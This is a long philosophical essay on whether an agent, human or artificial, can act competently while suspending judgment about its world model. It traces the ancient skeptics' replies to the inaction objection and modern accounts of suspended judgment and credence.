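# Acting competently while suspending judgment about one's own model of the world

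## What it means to suspend judgment about a model of the world

To suspend judgment about a claim is to consider it and then neither affirm nor deny it (the Greek word is *epochê*). People do this easily about remote matters, such as whether there is life on Mars. It is harder to see how anyone could suspend judgment about the model of the world they are acting on. The ancient Stoics thought this impossible because they held that nobody acts without first accepting some impression as true. Their opponents, the skeptics, said they lived this way every day. A similar question comes up in decision theory, which studies how to choose when one does not know what will happen, and in the design of AI agents, which must act in surroundings they can only partly observe.

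### Agents, policies and world models

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of an aim. One example is a courier with parcels to deliver and a street map that may be out of date. The courier sees a junction, picks a turning, sees where it leads and picks again. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes this loop in the notation engineers use for artificial agents. The agent's history, *h*ₜ, is everything it has observed and done up to time *t*, and its task is *g*. The agent picks actions using a policy, a rule that gives each available action *a*ₜ a probability based on the history and task, written π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *g*). The expression doesn't include the actual state of the city because the courier has only the history to go on.

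The courier's world model is whatever lets the courier predict the results of an action, mostly the map and some knowledge of five o'clock traffic. Researchers use the term for very different things, from simulators to programs that generate video. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Such a model can leave out most of the world, as a street map leaves out the trees. A policy doesn't have to include an explicit world model. For example, a courier who has learned one route by heart can follow it without looking at the map. But Zhu adds that acting well often requires an agent to capture some of the same information implicitly.

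Competence is success that does not depend on luck. A competent courier delivers on time on most days and in most districts. In Zhu's formalism, the quantity to maximise is an agent's expected total reward, averaged over the environments and tasks it may meet. This quantity does not include belief, so anyone who claims that competent action requires belief has to argue for it.

Someone who believes that a bridge is open takes that claim to be true, and someone who disbelieves it takes the claim to be false. Philosophers also work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. A courier with a credence of 0.9 that the bridge is open is fairly confident that it is, but not certain.

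### Suspension, disbelief and having no opinion

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, the fullest surviving account of ancient skepticism, Sextus Empiricus described suspension as a state in which "we neither deny nor affirm anything". Suspending judgment therefore differs from disbelief. A courier who thinks the map is wrong, for example, has made up their mind about it and will plan around the error.

Distinguishing suspension from simply having no opinion takes more work, and much of the recent discussion goes back to the philosopher Jane Friedman. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) tried to define suspension as a lack of belief plus further conditions, and found counterexamples to each version. Lacking a belief is not enough, because cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgment about it. Having also considered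 the question is not enough either. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to wonder whether her mother sat on the jury in a bank robbery trial in 1970, but forgets about it when the plumber arrives. She has considered the question and has no belief either way, yet she never reached the point of suspending judgment. Adding active resistance to belief does not solve the problem, since someone terrified of spiders may refuse to form any view about their eyesight purely to avoid thinking about them.

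The last candidate is a lack of belief held for the right kind of reason, such as poor evidence. Friedman responds with the example of a person who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out, and who then learns that NASA has developed a test. The person no longer has that reason but is still agnostic. One could object that the person now has a new reason, since the results are not in yet. Friedman therefore changes the example so that NASA announces that Martians exist, and the person, after years of agnosticism, is slow to believe it. The example works if attitudes can outlast the reasons for them, as beliefs plainly can. Friedman concludes that suspension is an attitude in its own right, a settled indecision about a question. Someone who suspends judgment may still lean one way.

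Others agree that suspending judgment is more than lacking a belief, but disagree about what else it involves. Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, defends the rival idea that to suspend judgment is partly to have a belief about one's own state of mind. Dunphy (2023), in *Sextus and the Nature of Suspension*, finds a similar view in Sextus, on which one suspends judgment when one believes that one cannot yet tell, because the cases on both sides appear equally strong. Suspending judgment about everything is at least conceivable on Friedman's account, but on accounts like Masny's, anyone who suspends judgment still has a belief about themselves. Dunphy thinks Sextus could accept this, since on the reading Dunphy favours, a skeptic may have beliefs about how things appear to them.

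Friedman later ties suspension to inquiry, arguing in *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017) that people suspend judgment about a question exactly when they have it on their agenda and are open to information that would answer it. She traces the idea to Sextus, who described the skeptics as still investigating. Dunphy doubts this reading because Sextus often presents suspension as the conclusion of an inquiry. Matthew McGrath objects to the view itself, since someone might suspend judgment, decide that the evidence is too messy, and put the question aside until next year. In *suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (2024), Friedman answers that an inquiring attitude need not produce any activity, just as someone can be curious about something for years and never look it up. This answer saves the view but weakens what "inquiring" means. On Friedman's account, a courier who suspends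 judgment about the map would remain ready to notice a street that is not on it.

### Why suspension is not a credence of one half

A person can suspend judgment about a claim without having a credence of exactly one half in it. *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts* (del Rio, 2022) describes a lottery in which 500,001 tickets win and 500,000 lose. Someone who knows these numbers should have a credence slightly above one half that their own ticket is a winner. But they should surely suspend judgment about whether it is, just as they should if the numbers of winning and losing tickets were equal.

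According to an argument of Friedman's that Del Rio reports, the problem can't be fixed by letting suspension cover a modest range of credences around the middle. Suppose the courier arrives in an unfamiliar city with ten bridges, has no evidence about any of them, and has a credence of one half that each is open, treating the bridges as independent. Then the credence that all ten are open must be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the credence that at least one is open must be about 0.999. Friedman thinks that if the courier may suspend judgment about each bridge for lack of evidence, the courier may also suspend judgment about these two combined claims, since there is no evidence about them either. So the range must run at least from 0.001 to 0.999. With enough bridges, it would have to include any given credence strictly between 0 and 1.

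Several other philosophers accept this argument. Its most doubtful step is allowing suspension on the combined claims, since one could insist that a person with a credence of 0.001 in something ought to disbelieve it. Granting the step has awkward results. If every credence short of certainty counts as suspension, then belief requires a credence of exactly 1, yet people believe that their car is where they parked it while knowing that thieves exist. And on the standard rule for updating credences on new evidence, a credence of 1 can never fall, so a rational person could never give up a belief. Some philosophers try to soften these results by letting credences vary with what is at stake. Del Rio replies that when someone asks him to bet his life for a penny that it is 5:26, he declines the bet but still believes that it is 5:26.

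Del Rio concludes that any account that infers suspension from a person's credences faces a serious problem. If that is right, two couriers could have the same credence about every street in the city while only one has suspended judgment about the map.

### Four ways to suspend judgment about a world model

When people talk of suspending judgment about a whole world model, they may have at least four different conditions in mind.

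An agent might have no world model at all, as when the courier leaves the map at home and follows a practiced sequence of turns. On Friedman's account, the courier is not suspending judgment because, like the cavemen, the courier has taken up no attitude to any question. An agent that did well without a world model would still show that competence does not require beliefs about the world. Whether an agent can really lack a model is uncertain, since Zhu remarks that even a bare policy can be viewed as containing one implicitly.

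Another courier plans every route by the map and follows its turns, but declines to say whether it is accurate. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means using a claim as a premise in reasoning and action without believing it. This sense of suspending judgment is the closest to how the ancient skeptics described themselves. An outsider may find it hard to tell such a courier from one who believes the map.

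A third condition is to spread credence over several models. Suppose the courier owns two editions of the map, which differ over one bridge. The route over the bridge takes 10 minutes if the bridge is still there and 40 if not. The ring road takes 20 minutes either way. With a credence of 0.6 in the edition that shows the bridge, the expected time over the bridge is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 22 minutes, so the courier should take the ring road. With a credence of 0.7, the expected time is 19 minutes, so the courier should take the bridge. This courier believes neither map, but has committed to a specific credence, and the choice of route depends on it. The two credences also add up to 1, so the courier is certain that one of the editions is right.

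Finally, an agent can keep a set of models and put no weights on them. The courier carries both editions and has no idea how likely either is to be correct. Without weights, the courier cannot compute an average and needs another rule for choosing, such as guarding against the worst case. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot. Economists call uncertainty Knightian when an agent has no grounds to assign probabilities.

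The last two conditions both require a list of candidate models, but suspension as Friedman understands it does not. She points out that anyone who understands the question of what the earth's core is made of can suspend judgment about it, including people who lack the concept of sulfur and so can't consider one of the possible answers. Similarly, the courier can suspend judgment about how the streets now run without being able to draw up the possible street plans. So an agent that spreads its credence over a list of models, or refuses to weigh them, may still take more for granted than a thorough skeptic would.

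The answer to whether an agent can act competently while suspending judgment may differ across these cases. A proof that spreading credence over ten models leads to good decisions does not show that the courier is coherent in accepting the map without believing it. The success of a drilled routine is also weak evidence about an agent that has considered its model and remains undecided.

### The ancient parties and their reasons

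The original dispute concerned the criterion of truth, a standard for deciding which impressions to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), two schools that began in the generation before the first skeptical Academics claimed to have one. Epicurus, founder of the Epicurean school, held that all sense perceptions are true and tested theories against them. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, who died around 263 BCE, relied on a special class of impressions that by themselves make it clear that they show things as they are. Arcesilaus (316/5–241/0 BCE) attacked both positions and turned Plato's school, the Academy, to skepticism when he became its head in the 260s. Carneades (214–129/8 BCE) continued the argument against later Stoics. In the first century BCE, Aenesidemus left the Academy because he found it too ready to assert things, and revived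 a more radical skepticism. His followers called themselves Pyrrhonists, after the earlier figure Pyrrho (365/60–275/70 BCE), and the movement ended with Sextus Empiricus in the second century CE.

The skeptics suspended judgment because the arguments on opposite sides seemed to them equally strong. Arcesilaus was the first to do so for this reason, as the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius records in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 edition). Arcesilaus also argued against the Stoics that for any true impression, however clear, there might be a false one indistinguishable from it, in which case no impression can show by itself that it is true.

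Sextus made a skill of setting arguments against each other. The same tower looks round from a distance and square from close up. If someone inferred divine providence from the order of the heavens, he pointed out that good people often fare badly and bad people well. When someone claimed to be able to settle such a conflict, Sextus asked what would settle it. Any answer needs support, and that support needs more support, without end, unless the person argues in a circle or stops at an assumption. An opponent has as much right to assume the opposite. The courier who checks one map against another faces the same difficulty on a small scale when asked why the second map deserves trust.

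Sextus explained equal strength as neither side seeming more probable than the other. This resembles a credence of one half more closely than Friedman's indecision does, because Friedman's allows for leaning toward one side. But Sextus would not assert that the two sides were equal. He reported only that they seemed equal to him at the time, and he might well have thought that an agent with a firm credence of one half had decided too much.

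When he could not refute a theory, he pointed out that if it is sound, it was already sound before its founder was born, though nobody could see that yet. An opposing theory may likewise exist now without anyone being able to see that it is sound, so it is too soon to assent.

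## The objection that no one can act without belief

Critics of ancient skepticism argued that a person with no beliefs could not act. Scholars call this the inaction objection, after the Greek *apraxia*. It assumes that nobody acts without believing something and that someone who suspends judgment about everything believes nothing, so such a person never acts. Since the skeptics did walk, eat and argue, critics could also conclude that they had beliefs after all. *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs* (Grgić, 2016) combines the two arguments into a dilemma in which skeptics either apply their skepticism to daily life and do nothing, or act and thereby abandon it.

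### Aristotle on plants and precipices

Aristotle died in 322 BCE, before the Academy turned to skepticism. His argument in the *Metaphysics* was against people who deny the principle of non-contradiction and hold that the same claim can be both true and false. He argued that someone who says yes and no to everything says nothing intelligible. He also asked how someone who makes no judgment, and thinks a thing no more than he fails to think it, differs from a vegetable. Aristotle then turned to how people act. A man who thinks he ought to walk to Megara sets off instead of staying at home. If there is a well or a precipice in his way, he goes round it, evidently because he thinks it would be bad to fall in and does not equally think that it wouldn't be. Aristotle concluded that nobody is really in the condition his opponents describe.

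In *Scepticisme, apraxia et rationalité*, Machuca (2019) classes this as a charge of inconsistency rather than inaction. Aristotle assumes that his opponents act, and accuses them of not meaning what they say. The argument needs some changes to apply to a skeptic, because Aristotle's opponent affirms both that the well is dangerous and that it is not, while a skeptic affirms neither. To show that the skeptic is inconsistent, a critic must show that walking around the well requires a judgment, and that fear or habit would not be enough. The Stoic theory of action implies that a judgment is required.

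### The Stoic theory of action

On the Stoic theory, an action begins with an impression (*phantasia*), which is how something strikes the agent. A courier comes to a river and has the impression that the bridge is open. Human impressions are thoughts, but a person can have a thought without believing it. Vogt (2012), in *Appearances and Assent*, gives the example of someone who wakes from a bad dream with the thought that there is a monster under the bed, but knows there isn't. Some impressions, which Vogt calls practical impressions in *Scepticism and action* (2010), present an action as the thing to do. The courier might have the practical impression that it is time to cross.

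The courier can now assent to the impression (accept it as true), reject it, or withhold judgment. On the Stoic view, assent to a practical impression is the same thing as an impulse (*hormê*) to act, so a courier who accepts that it is time to cross will cross unless something external gets in the way. The Stoics therefore thought that suspending judgment about everything would make action impossible, because a skeptic who never assents to practical impressions has no impulse to act.

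Assent also makes the crossing the courier's own act, rather than something that happens to the courier, as it would be if a crowd carried the courier onto the bridge. The courier can't help how the bridge looks, but accepting or rejecting the impression is up to the courier. Vogt explains that the Stoics meant people can follow standards, such as attending closely to the evidence and checking their reasoning. They did not mean that people can believe whatever they like, for instance in return for a million dollars. A courier who glances at a rotten bridge and walks onto it can fairly be blamed for accepting the impression too quickly.

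The objection therefore depends on treating belief as an act of judgment. Vogt points out that a critic who instead took beliefs to be whatever best explains a person's behavior would probably attribute beliefs to the skeptic, but neither side in the ancient debate thought of belief this way. (The modern argument that people's choices reveal their credences comes closer to this behavioral definition.) The behavioral definition makes the objection easy to defend, because a courier who regularly acts as though the bridge is open more or less counts as believing that it is. The Stoic definition makes the objection more interesting but harder to prove, because the critic must show that an act of acceptance lies behind everything people do, including the things they do without noticing.

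### What a cognitive impression guarantees

The Stoics thought some assents were better than others, and their standard was the cognitive impression. According to *Living in Doubt* (Obdrzalek, 2006), such an impression meets three conditions. Something real causes it, it represents that thing accurately, and it could not have come about if things had been otherwise. If the courier's impression that the bridge is open meets the first two conditions, the open bridge caused it and it represents the bridge correctly. It could meet both even if a closed bridge in bad light would have looked exactly the same. The third condition rules this out. A cognitive impression is therefore guaranteed to be true, and an agent who assented only to cognitive impressions would never have a false belief.

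The Stoics' ideal wise person assents only to cognitive impressions, so everything this person assents to is knowledge. Almost everyone else has only opinions. Arcesilaus attacked the last condition on cognitive impressions by arguing that a false impression could be indistinguishable from a true one, and the skeptics of the Academy supported this with examples of dreams, madness, and objects as alike as two eggs. If they were right, the wise person must either withhold assent from everything or risk error, and the Stoics could not allow a wise person to risk error. Obdrzalek presents the inaction objection as the Stoics' response. But showing that people would be helpless without cognitive impressions does not prove that people have them. The Stoics would also have to show that people are not helpless and that nothing else could explain why.

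### Colotes and the other philosophers

The Epicureans adopted the objection and used it against nearly all other philosophers. Colotes, a younger contemporary of Epicurus, wrote a book to show that nobody could live by the other philosophers' doctrines, and dedicated it to King Ptolemy. Its arguments survive because Plutarch wrote a reply some four hundred years later. According to Vander Waerdt (1989), in *Colotes and the Epicurean Refutation of Skepticism*, Colotes, not Epicurus, was the first Epicurean to use the argument against the skeptics. Epicurus died in 271 BCE, before Arcesilaus became head of the Academy.

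Colotes had to adapt the argument because the Epicureans, unlike the Stoics, trusted every sense impression and blamed error on the judgments people add. He argued that denying the truth of all impressions abolishes knowledge, and that life is impossible without knowledge. His targets included Democritus, Parmenides, Empedocles, Socrates and Plato as well as the skeptics. Vander Waerdt suggests he chose them because they all cast doubt on the evidence of the senses.

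Much of Colotes's book seems to have been mockery. Plutarch's *Against Colotes* reports that he asked why Socrates, who had said that he knew nothing for certain, put food into his mouth and not into his ear. Democritus had said that color and sweetness exist only by convention, and Colotes replied that anyone who held this view could not even form an idea of whether he was alive or dead. Plutarch answered that Epicurus had long called himself a follower of Democritus, and so, by Colotes's reasoning, had followed a teacher who taught him not to live. The retort is partly a debating point, but it also shows how badly the argument fits some of its targets. Democritus believed firmly in atoms and the void, so he had beliefs to act on, whatever the faults of his theory.

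Colotes objected to Arcesilaus by asking why someone who suspends judgment goes to the bath and not to a mountain, and why he walks to the door and not to the wall when he wants to go out to the marketplace. Even if a person could move about without making judgments, we would still need to explain why he picks the door every time.

This too is a charge of inconsistency, as Machuca notes, because it assumes that Arcesilaus does get to the marketplace. The Stoic Cleanthes made a similar accusation more politely. When someone complained that Arcesilaus did not do what he ought to, Cleanthes told the critic to stop, since Arcesilaus might abolish duty in his arguments but upheld it in his actions. Arcesilaus said that he was not flattered. Cleanthes replied that he was indeed flattering him by claiming that he said one thing and did another. Machuca treats the charge of inconsistency as a corollary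 of the charge of inaction, and this seems right. Walking to the door is inconsistent with suspending judgment only if nobody can walk to a door without a belief, which the skeptics disputed.

### Lucullus's speech

Cicero gave the Stoic case at length in a dialogue set at a country house near Naples. In it, the Roman general Lucullus reports the arguments of the philosopher Antiochus. Antiochus had studied under Philo, a member of the skeptical Academy, and later published a book against him.

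In Cicero's *Academica* (1933), the argument in Lucullus's speech that bears most directly on competence is about skill. Lucullus says that nobody can remember what they have not grasped, and that every craft consists of many things grasped and remembered. He concludes that if nothing can be grasped, a craftsman is no different from someone who knows nothing of the craft, and a harpist could not keep the rhythm or finish the piece. A harpist surely has to retain a good deal, but what she retains can guide her fingers correctly even if she couldn't tell it apart from a false memory that felt the same. The argument shows that skill requires reliable memory, but not that it requires memories that could not have been false, which is what Lucullus needs to show.

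Lucullus's central argument is that people must have an impression and assent to it before they can take any action, so anyone who does away with impressions or with assent "abolishes all action out of life". He reasons that living things differ from lifeless ones above all in that they do something, and that a completely inactive animal is inconceivable. One must therefore either deny that an animal has sensation or grant it the power to assent. He adds that vice is in our power because nobody does wrong without assenting. It would be absurd, he argues, if virtue were not in our power as well, but someone who assents to nothing has nothing in his power.

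Lucullus also says that the mind has to yield to clear impressions, as a scale has to sink when someone puts weights in it. If so, nobody can suspend judgment about anything clear, and the skeptics are wrong about their own state of mind. But Lucullus has just called assent voluntary, and his argument about virtue needs it to be. Vogt also reads the Stoics as denying that an impression forces assent, even when it is cognitive. A Stoic might answer that a mind which yields to the truth is following its own nature, and that virtue requires no other freedom. Even so, the claim that suspending judgment would stop action is a different objection from the claim that nobody can suspend judgment.

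Lucullus also seems to require too much for action. Earlier in the speech he says that nothing can set an impulse in motion unless the agent believes in it, which is impossible if the agent can't distinguish it from something false. On this account the courier can't cross the bridge without a cognitive impression. Machuca observes that the Stoics' official view was weaker, since they agreed that ordinary people assent to things they have not grasped and act on them all the time. If the argument applied to everyone, it would imply that almost nobody has ever acted, but Machuca suggests that Lucullus may be speaking only of the wise person.

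### What a skeptic would be unable to do

Critics made several different accusations against the skeptics under the name of inaction, and answering one may not answer the others.

The most drastic charge is that the skeptic could not move, or would not survive. In the version Sextus Empiricus recorded, all of life consists of choosing some things and avoiding others, so someone who does neither stays where he is, like a plant. To answer this, a skeptic has to explain what sets a person in motion if assent does not. The Stoics' critics answered that an impression and an impulse are enough for action. Plutarch wrote that this was why the skeptics' opponents had failed to frighten them off with the charge of inaction, which they had brought out of the Stoa like a Gorgon.

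A different complaint is that the skeptic has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Diogenes Laertius reported it with the example of a tower that looks both round and square. A skeptic who prefers neither impression will do nothing, and one who follows either of them no longer treats them as equally strong. The skeptic needs a standard for choosing that does not amount to a belief about which option is really better. Vogt distinguishes this charge of paralysis from the charge that the skeptic would be like a plant. Machuca thinks they are the same, because the inability to choose is what would keep the skeptic fixed in place like a plant.

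Obdrzalek follows the scholar Gisela Striker in dividing the objection along similar lines. The Stoics argued that without cognitive impressions people lack a criterion for the decisions that an orderly life requires, and that people who withhold assent cannot act at all. Machuca replies that Lucullus himself does not keep these arguments apart, since he claims that the lack of cognitive impressions would also make action impossible. This is a fair correction as an account of Cicero's text, but a story about Pyrrho suggests that the problems are distinct. He supposedly avoided nothing, whether carts, precipices or dogs, and stayed alive because his friends followed him around. The Pyrrho of this story can move but has no way of telling where not to go. Machuca treats the story as a further version of the objection, on which suspending judgment is incompatible with prudence.

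Even a skeptic who can move and has some way to choose may act only as an animal does. As Machuca says, dogs generally avoid cars and cliffs, so avoiding them does not show that someone is acting rationally. The Stoics considered passing judgment on impressions a mark of human reason, and behavior without it at best the behavior of an animal. Lucullus argues similarly that inquiry aims at discovery, and that nobody can discover something that remains uncertain. On this objection, the skeptic might still be competent in the way a dog is. But a courier has to plan a route through streets not yet in view, and whether a skeptic could do that depends on whether one can reason from a claim without endorsing it. Machuca thinks that skeptics can, and also doubts that other people act as rationally as the objection implies.

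The final objection is that a skeptic could not live a good life. Lucullus imagines a man who would endure any torture rather than break a promise, and asks why he would do so unless he had assented to things that cannot possibly be false. This is doubtful psychology, since people have also died for false doctrines. Strong conviction seems to be enough, even without a cognitive impression. But a thorough skeptic has no strong convictions either, so a weaker form of the problem remains. Aristocles, a later critic of the Pyrrhonists, asked what sort of citizen, judge or friend such a person would make, and what wrong he would hesitate to commit if he thought that nothing was really bad or unjust. Machuca replies that this describes someone who denies that anything is bad, whereas the Pyrrhonist suspends judgment about it. This distinction clears the Pyrrhonist of holding an immoral doctrine,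 but it may not reassure a friend who wants to know whether he will keep a promise.

In later work that Machuca discusses, Obdrzalek separates two ways of using the objection. The evidential argument is that if skepticism were true, there would be no action, or none of a certain kind, but there is such action, so skepticism is false. The pragmatic argument is a warning that anyone who became a skeptic would be unable to act, or to act well, and would not want that. The evidential argument works best against a positive thesis, such as the claim that nobody can grasp anything. A person who merely suspends judgment has put forward no thesis to refute, though their behavior might still be evidence that they have not really suspended judgment. The pragmatic argument does apply to them, but it shows at most that suspending judgment is a bad idea and gives no reason to think that any particular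 impression is true.

### Hume's version

David Hume took up the objection in 1748, in section XII of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding*. Baxter (2016), in *A Pyrrhonian Interpretation of Hume on Assent*, sets out the challenge as follows. A completely passive skeptic will soon die, and a skeptic who acts to stay alive must believe something. Nobody would eat out of hunger, for example, without believing that food relieves it.

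Hume wrote in *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy* that if everyone steadily followed the Pyrrhonists' principles, all talk and action would stop, and people would lie in a stupor until their unmet needs killed them. He argued mainly that people reason about matters of fact at every moment of ordinary life and could not survive otherwise. So, like the Stoics, he held that action needs belief. He also objected that such extreme skepticism could do no lasting good, though he thought a milder kind could teach people caution and modesty.

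Hume saw no real danger in Pyrrhonism, because "Nature is always too strong for principle". He thought a Pyrrhonist's arguments may bewilder people for a moment, but the most trivial event dispels the doubts, and the Pyrrhonist joins in the laughter at himself. Hume said that nobody had ever met a person who had no opinion on any subject. In his view, people trust their senses by instinct, almost before they can reason, and so do animals.

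This is a claim about human psychology, and it could be wrong about some people. The Pyrrhonists said that they lived without holding opinions, and they trained themselves to do it. Hume did not examine their practice in any detail. He relied on what he assumed everyone knows about how people behave, which is reasonable evidence about most people but weaker for someone who has trained for years. Lucullus made a similar claim with his image of the scale, but he explained it differently. He thought that the mind yields to impressions because they are clear and true, while Hume attributed the yielding to instinct and warned that instincts can deceive.

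Even if Hume was right that nobody can keep up universal suspension of judgment, the position could still be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of Hume, distinguishes whether skepticism is coherent from whether anyone could stick to it. Nobody can stay awake for a month, but the idea of doing so involves no contradiction. Hume conceded a good deal about coherence when he said that the skeptics' principles were difficult, if not impossible, to refute in the schools, and that people have to act, reason and believe without being able to answer the objections to doing so.

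## The reply that appearances are enough to act on

The Stoics held that a person must accept an impression as true before acting on it. Arcesilaus replied that this step is unnecessary. He wrote nothing, but Plutarch preserves his argument, which starts from three movements in the soul: impression, impulse and assent. People can't avoid having impressions, because their surroundings affect them. Impressions stir up impulses toward whatever seems to suit a person's nature. Someone who suspends judgment keeps both of these and gives up only assent, the movement that can lead to error. So if a bridge looks open to the courier and crossing seems the thing to do, the courier can start walking without concluding that the bridge is open.

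Colotes had asked why someone who suspends judgment heads for the door and not the wall. Plutarch answers that the door appears to him to be a door and the wall a wall, because suspending judgment removes his opinions without changing his senses. This was a good answer to give an Epicurean because it relies on the Epicureans' own trust in the senses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in its article on ancient skepticism. Plutarch also uses the Epicurean view that pleasure appears good, without any teaching, to anyone with senses and a body of flesh and blood. The skeptic has these too, and so will go after pleasant things without a theory about what is good.

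The Stoics would have disputed this reply, because on their theory the courier could not have the impulse to act without assenting to the appearance. According to Plutarch, they wrote long treatises on the point but never established it. He was hardly neutral, but the burden of proof does seem to be on the Stoics, since people often find themselves reaching for a falling cup without having noticed that they assented to anything.

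### Arcesilaus and the reasonable

A person who acts on impression and impulse alone looks rather like an animal responding to a stimulus. Thorsrud says in *Arcesilaus and Carneades* that they might get around in the world but could not decide to do anything. Competing impressions make the problem worse. At the river, crossing looks quick to the courier, but the planks look wet and the café on the corner looks warm. If every impression triggered an impulse, the courier would have conflicting impulses and might go nowhere.

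Arcesilaus therefore added that someone who suspends judgment about everything will regulate their choices by "the reasonable" (*eulogon*). According to Sextus, whom Thorsrud quotes, he argued that happiness comes from prudence, and that prudence shows itself in right actions. A right action is one that, once done, has a reasonable justification. So a person who attends to the reasonable will act rightly and be happy.

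It is hard to say what this justification could be. A justification normally explains why the agent decided as they did, but Arcesilaus's agent has made no judgment. Thorsrud suggests that the agent may be able to say only that the action seemed appropriate given what they wanted and how things looked. The courier could say that the planks looked wet and the ring road looked dry. But this does not show that the courier was right to take the ring road, so it is unclear why people who can say such things should be happy.

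Arcesilaus may have been using the Stoics' own terms to argue against them. The Stoics said that only the wise person performs right actions, while everyone else can at best perform appropriate ones, which they defined as actions with a reasonable justification. Arcesilaus defined right action itself this way. If there are no cognitive impressions, this is the only kind of right action anyone can perform. On this reading, he need not have believed the account. But he can't have adopted the Stoic idea of a reasonable justification unchanged. For the Stoics, such a justification shows that a claim is more likely to be true than false, and anyone who accepted that would have formed an opinion.

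Some scholars have wondered why Arcesilaus answered the Stoics at all. On the Stoics' own principles, the wise person assents only to cognitive impressions, so if none exist, the Stoic sage is the one who cannot act. Thorsrud replies that a teacher who urged people to suspend judgment would have struggled to attract students without showing that such a life was possible. He adds that Arcesilaus could have suspended judgment about his own account while living in the way it describes. This seems right, since a description of how someone acts can be accurate even if that person doesn't believe it.

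The account still leaves out how the courier compares the options. Finding the ring road more reasonable than the bridge sounds much like judging that it is the better route. Carneades later explained more fully how to compare impressions. Sextus relied less on comparison and more on the ordinary habits of life.

### The four guides in Sextus

In *Outlines of Skepticism* (1996 translation), Sextus Empiricus gives the word "criterion" two meanings. It can mean a standard for deciding what is real, which the skeptics do not claim to have, or a standard for action, which people attend to in daily life when they do one thing and not another. The skeptic's standard for action is appearance. Honey appears sweet whether or not the taster wants it to, so nobody disputes that it appears sweet. People can dispute only whether the honey is as it appears. Sextus says that the skeptics hold to appearances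 and follow the ordinary routine of life without beliefs, since they "cannot be wholly inactive".

The first is the guidance of nature, by which he means that people can naturally perceive and think. The courier sees that the road bends left at the river and thinks about what lies beyond it, without first deciding to trust eyes or mind. Thinking requires concepts, and critics said that nobody could have concepts without accepting some assumptions. Sextus borrowed his answer from his opponents' own theories, which held that people acquire their basic concepts in childhood, before they can assent to anything. A skeptic can therefore use the concept of a bridge without having accepted a doctrine about bridges.

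Feelings guide people by compulsion, as when hunger drives the skeptic to food and thirst drives him to drink. Laws and customs are the next guide. Sextus's example is that skeptics accept, for everyday purposes, that piety is good and impiety bad. The last guide is instruction in skills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) illustrates it with an apprentice carpenter who makes a table the way his teacher does, without holding that the teacher's way is correct.

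Vogt reads the list roughly as a rule for choosing which appearances to act on, with the skeptic guided only by impressions that fit an ordinary way of life. That would explain why a skeptic who has just heard a convincing argument that bodies do not exist still eats lunch. Grgić objects that two items on the list can conflict. Someone may be hungry and have a sandwich in front of them, but also be used to following a law that forbids eating on that day. This person cannot use the list to decide whether to eat. Grgić also points out that compulsion accounts for less of what people do than it seems to. A person can't help feeling hot, but moving to a cooler spot appears to take a further decision.

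Grgić concludes that appearances are a criterion only in a minimal sense. The skeptics cannot reject them and have nothing else to go by after all their inquiries. The four parts then describe what people typically do, and the skeptic does these things too. This reading handles the sandwich example better, but it weakens the reply as an account of competence. It explains why the skeptic will do recognizably human things, but not why the skeptic would do them well, which depends mostly on skills.

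### How a skeptic can predict

Sextus was a doctor, and the doctors of his time disagreed about whether their skill needed a theory. The Rationalists tried to discover the hidden causes of disease and based their treatments on them. The Empiricists relied on observation and memory. Galen, a physician of the second century CE, described their method in a passage quoted in *Skeptical Science* (Bullock, 2015). The Empiricists tried to remember which events they had seen happen together, before or after one another, and whether this happened always, for the most part, half of the time or rarely. For example, death always follows a wound to the heart. Galen compared the Empiricists' attitude toward medicine to the skeptic's attitude toward the whole of life.

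Sextus's surname, Empiricus, marks him as a member of this school, but he wrote that a skeptic might do better to adopt the methods of a third school, the Methodists. He objected that the Empiricists claimed hidden things cannot be known, which is itself a claim about hidden things. The Methodists made no such claim. They let the patient's apparent condition guide treatment, and Sextus considered this the same kind of response as acting on a feeling such as thirst. Scholars have not settled why he recommended a school that was apparently not his own. With either approach, a doctor could treat patients while suspending judgment about what was going on inside them.

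To explain how such a doctor could predict anything, Sextus used a distinction between two kinds of sign. People need signs only for what is not already evident. Some things are hidden just for the moment, as Athens is from someone who is elsewhere. Other things are hidden by nature, so that nobody can ever observe them, although philosophers claim to infer them. One example was a set of invisible pores in the skin, whose existence they inferred from sweat. (Nothing can be a sign of what is completely unknowable, such as whether the number of stars is odd or even.)

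A commemorative sign reminds someone of a thing that is temporarily hidden. Smoke reminds people of fire because they have seen the two together before. A scar likewise recalls a past wound, and a wound to the heart signals a coming death. An indicative sign is supposed to reveal something hidden by nature, as the movements of a body were supposed to reveal a soul. A doctor relies on an indicative sign when taking a symptom to reveal an unobservable cause, and on a commemorative sign when remembering how earlier patients with that symptom fared.

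Sextus accepted commemorative signs because everyone relies on them in daily life. He argued against indicative signs, which he thought the dogmatists had invented, but said his aim was to suspend judgment about them, not to show that they do not exist. Bullock suggests a further reason for treating the two differently. Someone who sees smoke can check for a fire, but nobody can check for a soul, so an indicative sign would have to rule out every other explanation by itself. In Bullock's example, a butterfly's flight can prove that it has a soul only if it also proves that the butterfly is not a disguised drone.

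Sextus judged whole sciences in a similar way. He approved of farming, navigation and a kind of astronomy that predicted droughts, storms, plagues and earthquakes from what people had observed in the sky. He attacked the Chaldean astrologers, who used the stars at a person's birth to predict their character and how they would die. As Bullock notes, the astronomers and the astrologers both made predictions, so a skeptic evidently does not object to prediction itself. But the stars do not help predict earthquakes, so keeping to observation did not stop Sextus from approving of some worthless correlations, though it did leave him free to drop them when they failed.

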